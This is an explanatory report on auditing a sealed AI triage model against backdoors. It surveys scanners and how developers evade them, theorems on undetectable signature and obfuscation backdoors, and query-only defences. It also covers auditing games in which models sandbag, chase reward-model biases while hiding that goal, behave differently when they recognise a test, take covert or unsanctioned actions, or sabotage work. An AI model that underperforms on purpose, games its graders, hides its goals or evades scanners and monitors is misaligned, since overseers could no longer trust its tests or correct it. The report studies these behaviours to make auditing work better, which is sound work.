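| Microsoft's scanner, extracting training data | Bare chat markers and adjustable sampling settings | No | Yes, if the settings are adjustable |
| Microsoft's scanner, ranking candidates | Attention weights and token probabilities | No | Only in part |
| ToxScreen's gradient searches and σ test | Weights and gradients | No | No |

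If the enclave program accepts only referral letters and returns only an urgency level, ICLScan and self-feeding also fail, and the ministry can use only the look-up. The developer can therefore prevent most trigger searches by delivering a narrow interface, without anyone noticing that it has refused an audit. This is another reason for the contract to require the raw completion interface.

### What an alarm or a clean scan means

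Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true share of backdoored models. Out of 10,000 models, the scanner would produce these results:

| | Alarm | Clean scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not backdoored | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
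| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the chance that the model has a backdoor is 95 in 590, or 16%. Most alarms are false because clean models are much more common than backdoored ones. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor is 5 in 9,410, or 0.05%.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. If a second scanner with the same accuracy and unrelated errors also gave an alarm, the chance of a backdoor would rise to 78%. If the first scanner supplied a suspected trigger, the ministry can do better by adding that phrase to new letters and comparing its effect with that of harmless phrases of the same length. If the suspected trigger pushes most patients down the list and the harmless phrases have no effect, the ministry has found a dangerous fault, whether or not someone planted it.

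A clean scan may be less reassuring than the 0.05% suggests, because that figure assumes the scanner would catch 95% of the backdoors the ministry might face. Researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they built themselves, mostly with standard methods. A developer who wants to hide a backdoor can choose a different kind. The developer can also run published scanners before delivery and keep changing the model until it passes.

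Suppose that the scanner flags such a model no more often than a clean one, 5% of the time. The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan then depends on how many backdoors their makers designed to evade it:

| Share of backdoors designed to evade the scanner | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Half | 0.53% |
| All | 1.0% |

In the last row, the chance is 1%, the same as before the scan, so the ministry has learned nothing from the clean result. Repeating the scan does not help, because the same blind spot will produce the same result.

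Evading detection sometimes makes a model less useful. The models that evaded BAIT answered ordinary questions badly. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's behaviour whenever the trigger was absent. This worked for a planted negative tone in several smaller models, but it mostly failed for backdoors that switch off refusals, and it ruined the largest model they tried.

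*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested auditors with far better access than the ministry's. These auditors had the weights of both the suspect model and the original it came from. One kind of extra training hid the backdoor from methods that compare the two models' outputs or activations, and different changes hid it from methods that compare their weights. None of the tested methods withstood both, and the paper notes that some backdoors can in principle be undetectable. An auditor who used several methods would be harder to fool, but most of these methods can't be used on a sealed model.

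Often the developer can evade a scanner without specially training the model to do so. BAIT looks for a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence, and the look-up finds only triggers on its list. Both would miss a backdoor that lowers the ranking of patients with a certain combination of symptoms and district.

A clean scan is stronger evidence against data poisoning by an outsider than against a deliberate backdoor by the developer. An outsider who slips documents into the training data usually cannot test the finished model or control the rest of its training. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the examples to get past BAIT, which an outsider contributing a few hundred documents could not do. If the scanner has worked on similar models with realistic amounts of poison, a clean scan therefore justifies lowering the ministry's estimate of the risk of poisoning by an outsider, but not its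 estimate of the risk of a deliberate backdoor by the developer.

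## What no set of queries can rule out

A developer who knows how a scanner works can often evade it, and can try to evade any better scanner built later. In 2022 a group of cryptographers proved that, under assumptions that most modern encryption also depends on, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal.

### The black-box theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that will get the loan approved, so it can sell approvals. In the ministry's case, a dishonest developer could sell private clinics a way of wording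 their letters that moves their patients up the queue.

With this kind of backdoor, every letter has its own trigger that only the holder of the key can work out, whereas the scanners described earlier look for one phrase or one planted output.

Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and returns it along with a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly different input to which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting comparable to the length of a key. For every such tester, the following must hold for any constant c once n is large enough:

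|P(alarm, given a backdoored model) − P(alarm, given a clean model)| < 1/nᶜ

The tester's detection rate is practically the same as its false alarm rate, so a clean result gives the ministry almost no evidence about whether the model has such a backdoor.

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, every training method has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can detect just by sending inputs and reading outputs. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but almost all practical cryptography relies on them. The proof goes further and shows that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the clean original differ.

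The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature.

In a simplified version in the same paper, the chance that a given input activates the backdoor is 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, the ministry would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts to activate it by guessing. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take about 10²⁸ years, compared with 31,700 years for trying every three-token trigger.

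Better query access, such as to token probabilities and raw completions, would not help, because the backdoored model can run exactly the same calculation as the clean one on any input without a valid signature. Testing small variations of each input would not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a training method that guarantees no small change to an input can flip the model's answer. They show that a developer could still produce a model in which some small change to any input flips the answer, and that no efficient tester could distinguish it from a model with the guarantee.

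The ministry's statistical bounds still hold for ordinary letters, because the backdoor affects almost none of them, but they do not cover letters written by someone who holds the key.

If the ministry caught one of those letters, it could replay it and show that the letter's ranking changed when someone reworded it slightly. But the signature backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that examples of triggered inputs do not help anyone construct new ones, so the ministry would have evidence of a fault but could not produce a second example.

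### How much access to the weights would help

Even with a full copy of the weights, an auditor could not find an input that activates the signature backdoor. However, the auditor may be able to detect the backdoor without one, by spotting the signature check in the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the model.

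"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes backdoors that remain hidden from an auditor who has the weights. The main example uses random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the final layer. The developer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who has the weights and the training data still cannot distinguish the tampered model from a clean one without solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar result, based on a different assumption, covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block of larger models.

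The tampering is confined to the random numbers, so a proof that the developer ran the right training program on the right data would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered where those numbers came from. One weakness of the backdoor is that the same change activates it on every input, so anyone with one altered input and its original could use the trigger or expose it.

Modern language models are not trained with random Fourier features. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the network afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The method relies on a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten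 versions of two programs that behave identically. Cryptographers have candidate designs for it.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | Unproven assumption | Do triggered inputs help others make new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any | Answers only | One-way functions exist | No |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random Fourier features | Small networks with a random first layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Yes |
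| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network obfuscated after training | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |

The obfuscation result is less threatening for a sealed model than it first appears. It compares an obfuscated network that has a backdoor with an obfuscated network without one. Kalavasis and colleagues justify this comparison by noting that companies want to protect their intellectual property. The enclave already protects a sealed model, so its developer has little reason to obfuscate the network as well. An auditor who got inside the enclave and found an obfuscated network could not tell whether it had a backdoor, but could ask for an unobfuscated version and fail the model if the developer refused.

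Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a developer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive gradient descent. However, an auditor allowed to fine-tune the converted network would soon notice that it never learned anything, which would be a reason to reject it.

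An auditor with access to the weights can look for mechanisms that queries cannot reveal, such as a signature check, and can treat some kinds of concealment as suspicious in themselves, but still cannot rule out every backdoor.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

So far the auditor has had to judge the model before anyone uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender could recognise the trigger when it arrives. The ministry would then check each letter as it came in instead of certifying the model in advance. They study the question as a game, played with a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no:

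1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from the class and decides how common each input is.
2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

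The defender sees the function's full description and can win half the time by guessing. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

Defence is possible because step 2 draws the trigger x* at random after the attacker has committed to f. Without that order, defence would fail for the class of functions that return "urgent" for exactly one input and "routine" for all others. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, it could make x* the urgent input in f and choose an f* whose urgent input was somewhere else. Whichever pair the defender received, it would almost always see a function with one urgent input at a random place and an unrelated input for which the function returned "routine", so no strategy could do better than a coin toss.

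With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The best achievable chance is:

max(1/2, 1 − C × VC × ε)

Here C is a factor that stays between two fixed constants. In the strategy behind this result, the defender collects the suspect function's answers to a batch of random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

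Each batch has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers, which in the proof means about 1/(5ε) inputs. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, a batch can hold 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, the limit is 2,000 inputs, and the proof no longer guarantees anything better than guessing. So the defender in this game handles rare triggers most easily, even though they are the hardest to find by testing.

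The ministry could imitate this strategy using only the sealed model's answers, if its licence allowed that. It would train several small models on the sealed model's rankings of past letters, then send a clinician any new letter that most of them ranked differently from the sealed model. Many of these alarms would come from difficult cases the small models could not handle. The random draw would also no longer protect the ministry, because a real attacker chooses the trigger and could pick a letter that the small models were likely to get wrong.

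Computing time is another obstacle, because the strategy in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently from examples. Some defences are even faster. For example, with small decision trees whose inputs are all equally likely, the defender only has to check the length of the path an input takes through the tree, since an unusually long path suggests a trigger. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, but it requires access to the tree's internals.

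If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence against backdoors in polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers essentially any calculation a computer can finish in reasonable time. The defender has the function's complete description and may have been given the trigger itself, yet can do only negligibly better than guessing.

Large language models are far more complicated than decision trees, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in this proof. Christiano and colleagues still think trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense that makes triggers hard to recognise. They also point out that a defender with the key used to construct their backdoored function could easily find the trigger. Records of how the developer built the model might similarly make detection feasible when the weights alone do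 not.

They began this work because they were worried about a different problem: a model might learn to cooperate in training and misbehave elsewhere without anyone having planted the behaviour. In that case, the circumstances in which it misbehaved would not be chosen at random. They are reluctant to rely on defences that train new models, because similar training could produce the same fault. They have more hope for methods like the decision-tree check, which examine how a model reached its answer.

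### From the theorems to real models

These theorems establish what a developer could build, but none of the papers reports finding such a backdoor in a model that people use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". However, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a small working backdoor of this kind with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests could not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, although nothing proves that detection is hard at the sizes they tried.

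The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because testing would not reveal such a backdoor. A leaked key or a whistleblower would be more likely to expose one. The ministry's estimate of the risk should therefore depend on what it knows about the developer, such as who could alter the model before delivery and who would profit from doing so. A country that buys a triage model from a hostile state's supplier faces a greater risk than one that buys from a firm with a reputation to lose, even if both models pass the same tests.

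The theorems don't cover backdoors that an outsider introduces by poisoning the data, because they assume an attacker who controls the training process or can alter the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that an attacker who relied on data poisoning would probably fail to make the backdoor undetectable, because researchers have found statistical traces of poisoned examples inside trained models. Some of the scanners described earlier also find traces through queries. The theorems therefore give the ministry reason to worry about the developer's staff and anyone else who could edit the weights before delivery, but no new reason to worry about poisoned data or an unintended bias.

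Another objection is that the proofs mostly concern classifiers, which return a yes, a no or a single score. Their inputs are strings of bits or lists of numbers, for which a "small change" has an exact meaning, whereas language models take in text and write long, partly random answers. The objection is serious for the white-box results, since none of these papers proves one for a language model that a developer trained in the ordinary way and did not obfuscate. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a version for language models, but it also assumes that the attacker has a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text.

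The objection has much less force against the black-box theorem. In daily use, the triage model is a classifier that receives a letter and returns an urgency level. The signature argument requires only that the letter have room for a signature, and a page of prose does because it can vary in many harmless ways. The developer could even put the signature check in the enclave program, which would run it before passing the letter to the model, instead of in the weights. The ministry can rule this out by having an engineer read the program's source code and rebuild the program, but it cannot read the weights in the same way.

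### Defences that do not need detection

A different approach to backdoors is to treat every model as if it had one. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Two such defences come with proofs, and both need only queries.

**Input randomisation** comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. Instead of asking the model about one input, the user asks about many copies, adds different random noise to each, and averages the answers:

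g(x) = average over noise t of h(x + t)

Here h is the untrusted model, whose scores lie between −1 and 1, and σ is the typical size of the noise in each input value. For any two inputs x and y, the averaged scores satisfy:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ 3.84 × distance(x, y) / σ

This holds however malicious the model is. A change much smaller than σ cannot move the averaged score far, so a backdoor that relies on such a change stops working. The defence also needs fairly few queries, since about 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many values each input contains.

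But noise also blurs real differences between patients. If inputs are spread evenly over some region and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average error is guaranteed to grow by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in each input.

Suppose a patient's record consists of 100 measurements and the ministry wants no change of up to one unit to move the score by more than 0.25. It would need σ to be about 15.4. To guarantee that this added no more than 0.1 to the average error, L could be at most about 0.0003, so the true urgency would have to be nearly the same for very different patients. This is a worst-case calculation, and the loss of accuracy may be much smaller in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which networks stayed accurate under similar averaging, and the ministry could measure the loss on its own test cases.

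The more serious problem is that the user has to know how large a change the backdoor uses. A developer who knows the noise level σ can design the backdoor to use larger changes or a trigger that survives the noise. An attacker who wants to harm a particular patient can also corrupt the model's answers for every input close to that patient's record, which makes the average wrong too. The region is too small to noticeably affect the model's overall accuracy.

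**Oblivious defence** avoids that region. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, but gets some sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results. The random number disguises the original question, so a mistake that occurs only on x + y does not matter. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer removes most of the remaining errors.

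The same idea works on a model if the true answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose that the correct urgency score is close to 20 + 30a + 50b, where a and b are two measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, and patients are spread evenly over all combinations. One patient has a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, so the score should be 87, but a backdoor makes the model return 10. The defender knows that the pattern is roughly linear but does not know the numbers in it. The defence would run like this:

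1. Pick a random invented patient, say a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.
2. Pick another on the straight line that runs through the first invented patient and the real one, say a = 0.3 and b = 0.2. A special sampling rule ensures that each invented patient, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.
3. Ask the model to score both invented patients. It returns 55 and 39.
4. Extend the line. The score rose by 16 when both measurements rose by 0.2, so it rises by 8 for each 0.1. The real patient is another 0.4 along, which gives 55 + 4 × 8 = 87.
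5. Repeat with new pairs and take the median.

The defender never queries the model on the real patient's data, so the backdoor is never triggered. To make the result wrong, the developer would have to corrupt the answers for a large share of random patients, which an ordinary accuracy test would expose. If each attempt had a one in five chance of going wrong, the probability that most of 101 attempts would go wrong is below one in 100 million. Those attempts take 202 queries, and in general the number of queries does not depend on how many measurements each patient has.

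But extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model had returned 55.5 and 38.5 in step 3, the estimate would have been 89.5, turning errors of half a point into an error of 2.5. The errors grow further with more measurements. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one for n measurements, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For an answer within 4 points, that means 0.1 of a point with two measurements and 0.002 with 100. Even then, the attacker can choose where the answer falls within the δ margin. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a version that prevents the attacker from pushing answers systematically up or down, but it needs some correctly labelled cases and reduces the growth in error only modestly.

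Curved relationships are far more demanding. For a polynomial of degree k in n measurements, the model's ordinary errors must be smaller than the permitted final error by a factor of:

4 × (80nk²)ᵏ

With ten measurements and a quadratic formula, this comes to about 41 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a closely related and stricter guarantee. They have another method for yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, that are dominated by strong, simple patterns. It produces a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

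All these methods require the untrusted model to be accurate on average and the true answers to have the right structure. The user can test the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled cases, but usually has to assume that the true answers have the right structure. A dishonest developer cannot change that structure, because it is a fact about the world.

For a general language model, nobody knows of a suitable structure. No known formula derives the right ranking for one referral letter from the rankings of random other letters, and a third letter cannot be placed on a straight line between two others. Small random noise has no obvious equivalent in text either, since deleting one word can turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that, without some structure in the data, a defence that only queries the model cannot in general take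 much less work than learning the task from scratch, and a ministry that could do that would not need the sealed model. They leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data have the structure their methods require.

With text, a rough substitute would be to standardise the letters. The ministry could have its staff, or a model from an unrelated developer, copy the symptoms, measurements and dates from each letter into a fixed form, and send only the form to the sealed model. This would remove most of the free wording in which someone could hide a signature. No theorem supports this approach, and a key holder who could choose the reported measurements might still hide a signal in their last digits. Rounding the measurements would make that harder, but would also make the rankings somewhat less accurate.

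## What auditors gain from seeing inside the model

Even full access to the weights cannot rule out every backdoor, so the case for letting auditors look inside a model must depend on what they find in practice. Casper and colleagues argued for such access in 2024, and later experiments have supported some of their claims and weakened others.

### Searching for the worst case

An auditor can measure how the model usually behaves from a random sample of letters, but finding out how badly it can behave requires searching for inputs that make it fail. Casper and colleagues argue that this search works better with access to the model's internals. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, instead of guessing. Gradients help most with images, because a pixel can change by any small amount. In text, they only suggest replacements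 to try, because words can't be adjusted gradually. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with those that use internal access.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can also change its activations without changing the input. This may produce a backdoor's behaviour without its trigger phrase. But no input a person could write might produce the same activations, so the auditor would still have to show that the behaviour can occur in actual use.

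Later evidence weakens the claim for backdoors. The gradient searches in ToxScreen found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, so they would help the ministry defend against jailbreaks more than against planted triggers.

### Testing the parts separately

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor cannot study a model apart from its filters. Suppose a filter corrects some of the triage model's worst rankings before a nurse sees them. The system passes its tests, but the bad rankings reappear when an update changes the filter.

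The objection is right, but the ministry can address much of it without access to the model's weights. With the source code and the unfiltered answers, it could test the filter and the model separately. Only the network's internals would remain hidden.

### Evidence that a tendency is absent

Answers that show no sign of a tendency cannot, on their own, prove that a model lacks it. Casper and colleagues think internal evidence can do better, and they use flattery as an example. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be pandering to that user's politics.

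This is hard to apply to triage. An insurer's name often appears in the letter, so a classifier would find it in the activations of a fair model as easily as in those of an unfair one. If the classifier found nothing, that result would be only as reliable as the classifier. A full account of how the network computes its rankings would be much stronger evidence, but Casper and colleagues call such analysis an open challenge for large models. Since then, auditors have mostly used internal tools to find faults rather than to show that models have none.

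### Explaining a ranking

In the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. The ministry could ask the model why it ranked a patient low, but it should not present the answer to the family as the actual reason. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' justifications did not match how the models had reached their decisions. Black-box methods that estimate which words most affected a decision can also mislead.

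Comparing letters that differ only in the patient's address can show that the address changed the ranking, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of poverty, distance from a hospital or something else. An auditor with access to the model's internals could test for poverty with concept erasure, which means removing the information about poverty from the activations and checking whether the address still affects the ranking. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes concept erasure among the techniques it sorts by the access they need.

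Later work supports Casper and colleagues' distrust of what models say about themselves. It offers less support for the idea that internal tools give reliable explanations instead, because one such tool produced false confessions in AuditBench.

### Fine-tuning and deliberate underperformance

The claim about fine-tuning has held up best. A little extra training can restore abilities that a developer has suppressed, so an auditor who can fine-tune a model can learn what it is able to do as well as what it normally does.

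Seeing inside the model matters most if it is sandbagging, which means concealing its abilities during a test. A triage model might rank patients accurately only when their letters are in one hospital group's format, and make plausible mistakes on all other letters. Good triage models already disagree with clinicians so often that nobody would find these mistakes odd.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were harmless, though two of the harmless ones had odd habits to distract the auditors. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless its input contained a password. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its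 usual indentation. A blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without knowing which was which. It could read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations.

The blue team classified only one model correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models, and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. One of the models it judged to be sandbagging was an honest small model that the red team had padded with extra layers to look larger. Random guessing would do this badly 19% of the time, so the score alone proves little, but the team's confidence in its wrong answers is more worrying.

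In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer improved its scores so sharply that the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also stopped suspecting one of the harmless models. But it ran out of time before trying the method on hacking exercises, dropped its earlier suspicion of Oak, and finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis suggested that the method would have caught Oak as well.

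Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but only when the demonstration came from the same kind of task. An auditor of the triage model would therefore need correctly ranked referral letters, which the ministry has. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform for reasons of their own.

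The probes gave mixed results. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, and the auditing team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them. But they also raised false alarms on a model whose odd habit was using double negatives. The rules favoured the probes, because the red team was not allowed to train its models against them.

### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automated grader that predicts which answers people will prefer. The secret goal was to get high scores from the grader, whether or not the answers helped the user. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in such graders,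 such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, and then trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. AI agents can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. The researchers had developed their agents on this same game, so the results may overstate how well the agents perform.

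Part of the advantage in this game therefore came from outside-the-box access, which a developer could grant without exposing any weights.

Black-box methods were not useless in the original game. Sampling the user's turn revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to complete a third-person description of an assistant that behaved strangely did so in 11.4%. At the lower rate, 250 samples would very probably include at least one revealing answer:

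1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

At the higher rate, 25 samples would be enough. The auditor would still have to recognise the clue among hundreds of harmless answers.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from a public one and trained it harder not to confess. Both methods then almost never worked. The researchers drew only 100 samples with each, and a method with a true success rate of 1.2% would find nothing about 30% of the time. But the drop from 11.4% is too large to be due to chance.

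Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. Among the 20 most active features, one was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the invented documents about biased graders, which links the behaviour to its cause. An auditor might still have missed it, because in the original public model it activates mainly on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a real team.

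Together, these results only slightly favour inside access for finding hidden goals. In AuditBench, which covers far more models, the investigator did best with black-box tools.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of a web-search test, the model identified which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A triage model with this ability could treat invented patients fairly and real ones unfairly.

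The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that edit the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes write that they are probably being tested. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, summarises an experiment it ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, meaning ones it concealed.

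| Change to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing remarks about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserting such remarks | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Because the rate moved in the expected direction both times, the remarks probably affected the behaviour. An auditor who had seen only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

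A model can also register that it is in a test without writing so. Researchers look for this with a probe, which they can build from two sets of prompts, one that resembles tests and one that resembles ordinary use. In a simple version:

d = average of a over test-like prompts − average of a over ordinary prompts

score = a · d

Here a is the list of activations at one point in the network, and the dot means multiplying a and d number by number and adding the results. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state during tests. Subtracting d from the activations while the model runs should make it behave more as it would in ordinary use.

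Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which combined such probes with a tool that translates activations into words. The analysis found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being in a test in only 0.8%. In other work, a newer translation tool found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. The percentages are uncertain because nobody has an independent record of when a model has recognised a test, and a probe may partly respond to prompts that are only artificial in style. The suppression experiments are better evidence because they changed the models' behaviour.

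Queries alone cannot show whether a model answered differently because it recognised a test. An auditor can make a prompt look more or less like a test, but the new wording itself might also explain a different answer. The auditor can keep the prompt the same by editing the model's reasoning instead, cutting or adding a remark about testing and letting the model continue from there. Apollo points out that standard black-box access does not allow such edits. The ministry could probably make them through the raw completion interface if the enclave program also returned the model's reasoning. If the model is aware of a test but does not say so, the auditor would need to read its activations to detect that awareness and change them to suppress it.

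Without evidence from inside the model, experts can disagree about what a good result means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

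The ministry need not assume, as Apollo advises evaluators to, that a model's awareness of being tested affects every black-box result. If the ministry replays last month's real letters through the same program with the same system prompt, nothing in the input distinguishes the test from normal use. Awareness is a greater threat to staged tests, such as an invented conversation in which an insurer offers the model a bribe, and the search for hidden loyalties depends on staged tests.

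### The case for testing behaviour

Cen and Alur defend black-box access on the grounds that a model's answers determine its effects, such as a patient's place in the queue, whatever its activations were. Developers can train many different models from the same data with the same procedure, so an auditor who studies only the data or the procedure cannot say how the finished model will behave. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well, though an inspector who had examined every component would still want the crash test.

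Black-box tests also don't require a theory of how the model works. The ministry can run the same letters on every new version, even if the developer changes the architecture completely, whereas an auditor who uses probes might have to rebuild and revalidate them. Black-box tests also reveal less about the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

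Behavioural audits can catch serious misconduct. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human reviewer who had two hours to judge the models identified all five correctly. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because the few incriminating transcripts were outnumbered by thousands of merely erratic ones. The reviewer found the incriminating transcripts by reading those with the worst scores. However, nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

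The same kind of audit can measure how often a commercial model misbehaves. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind placed its Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that rewarded sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, such as getting carried away with a role.

Where a model can recognise the test, evaluation awareness undermines Cen and Alur's claim that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. However, they regard queries only as the necessary minimum, and would add more access depending on what the auditor has to prove. In one of their examples, Facebook at one time gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the company's own researchers found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately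 likely to contain misinformation. An earlier look at the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider the weighting.

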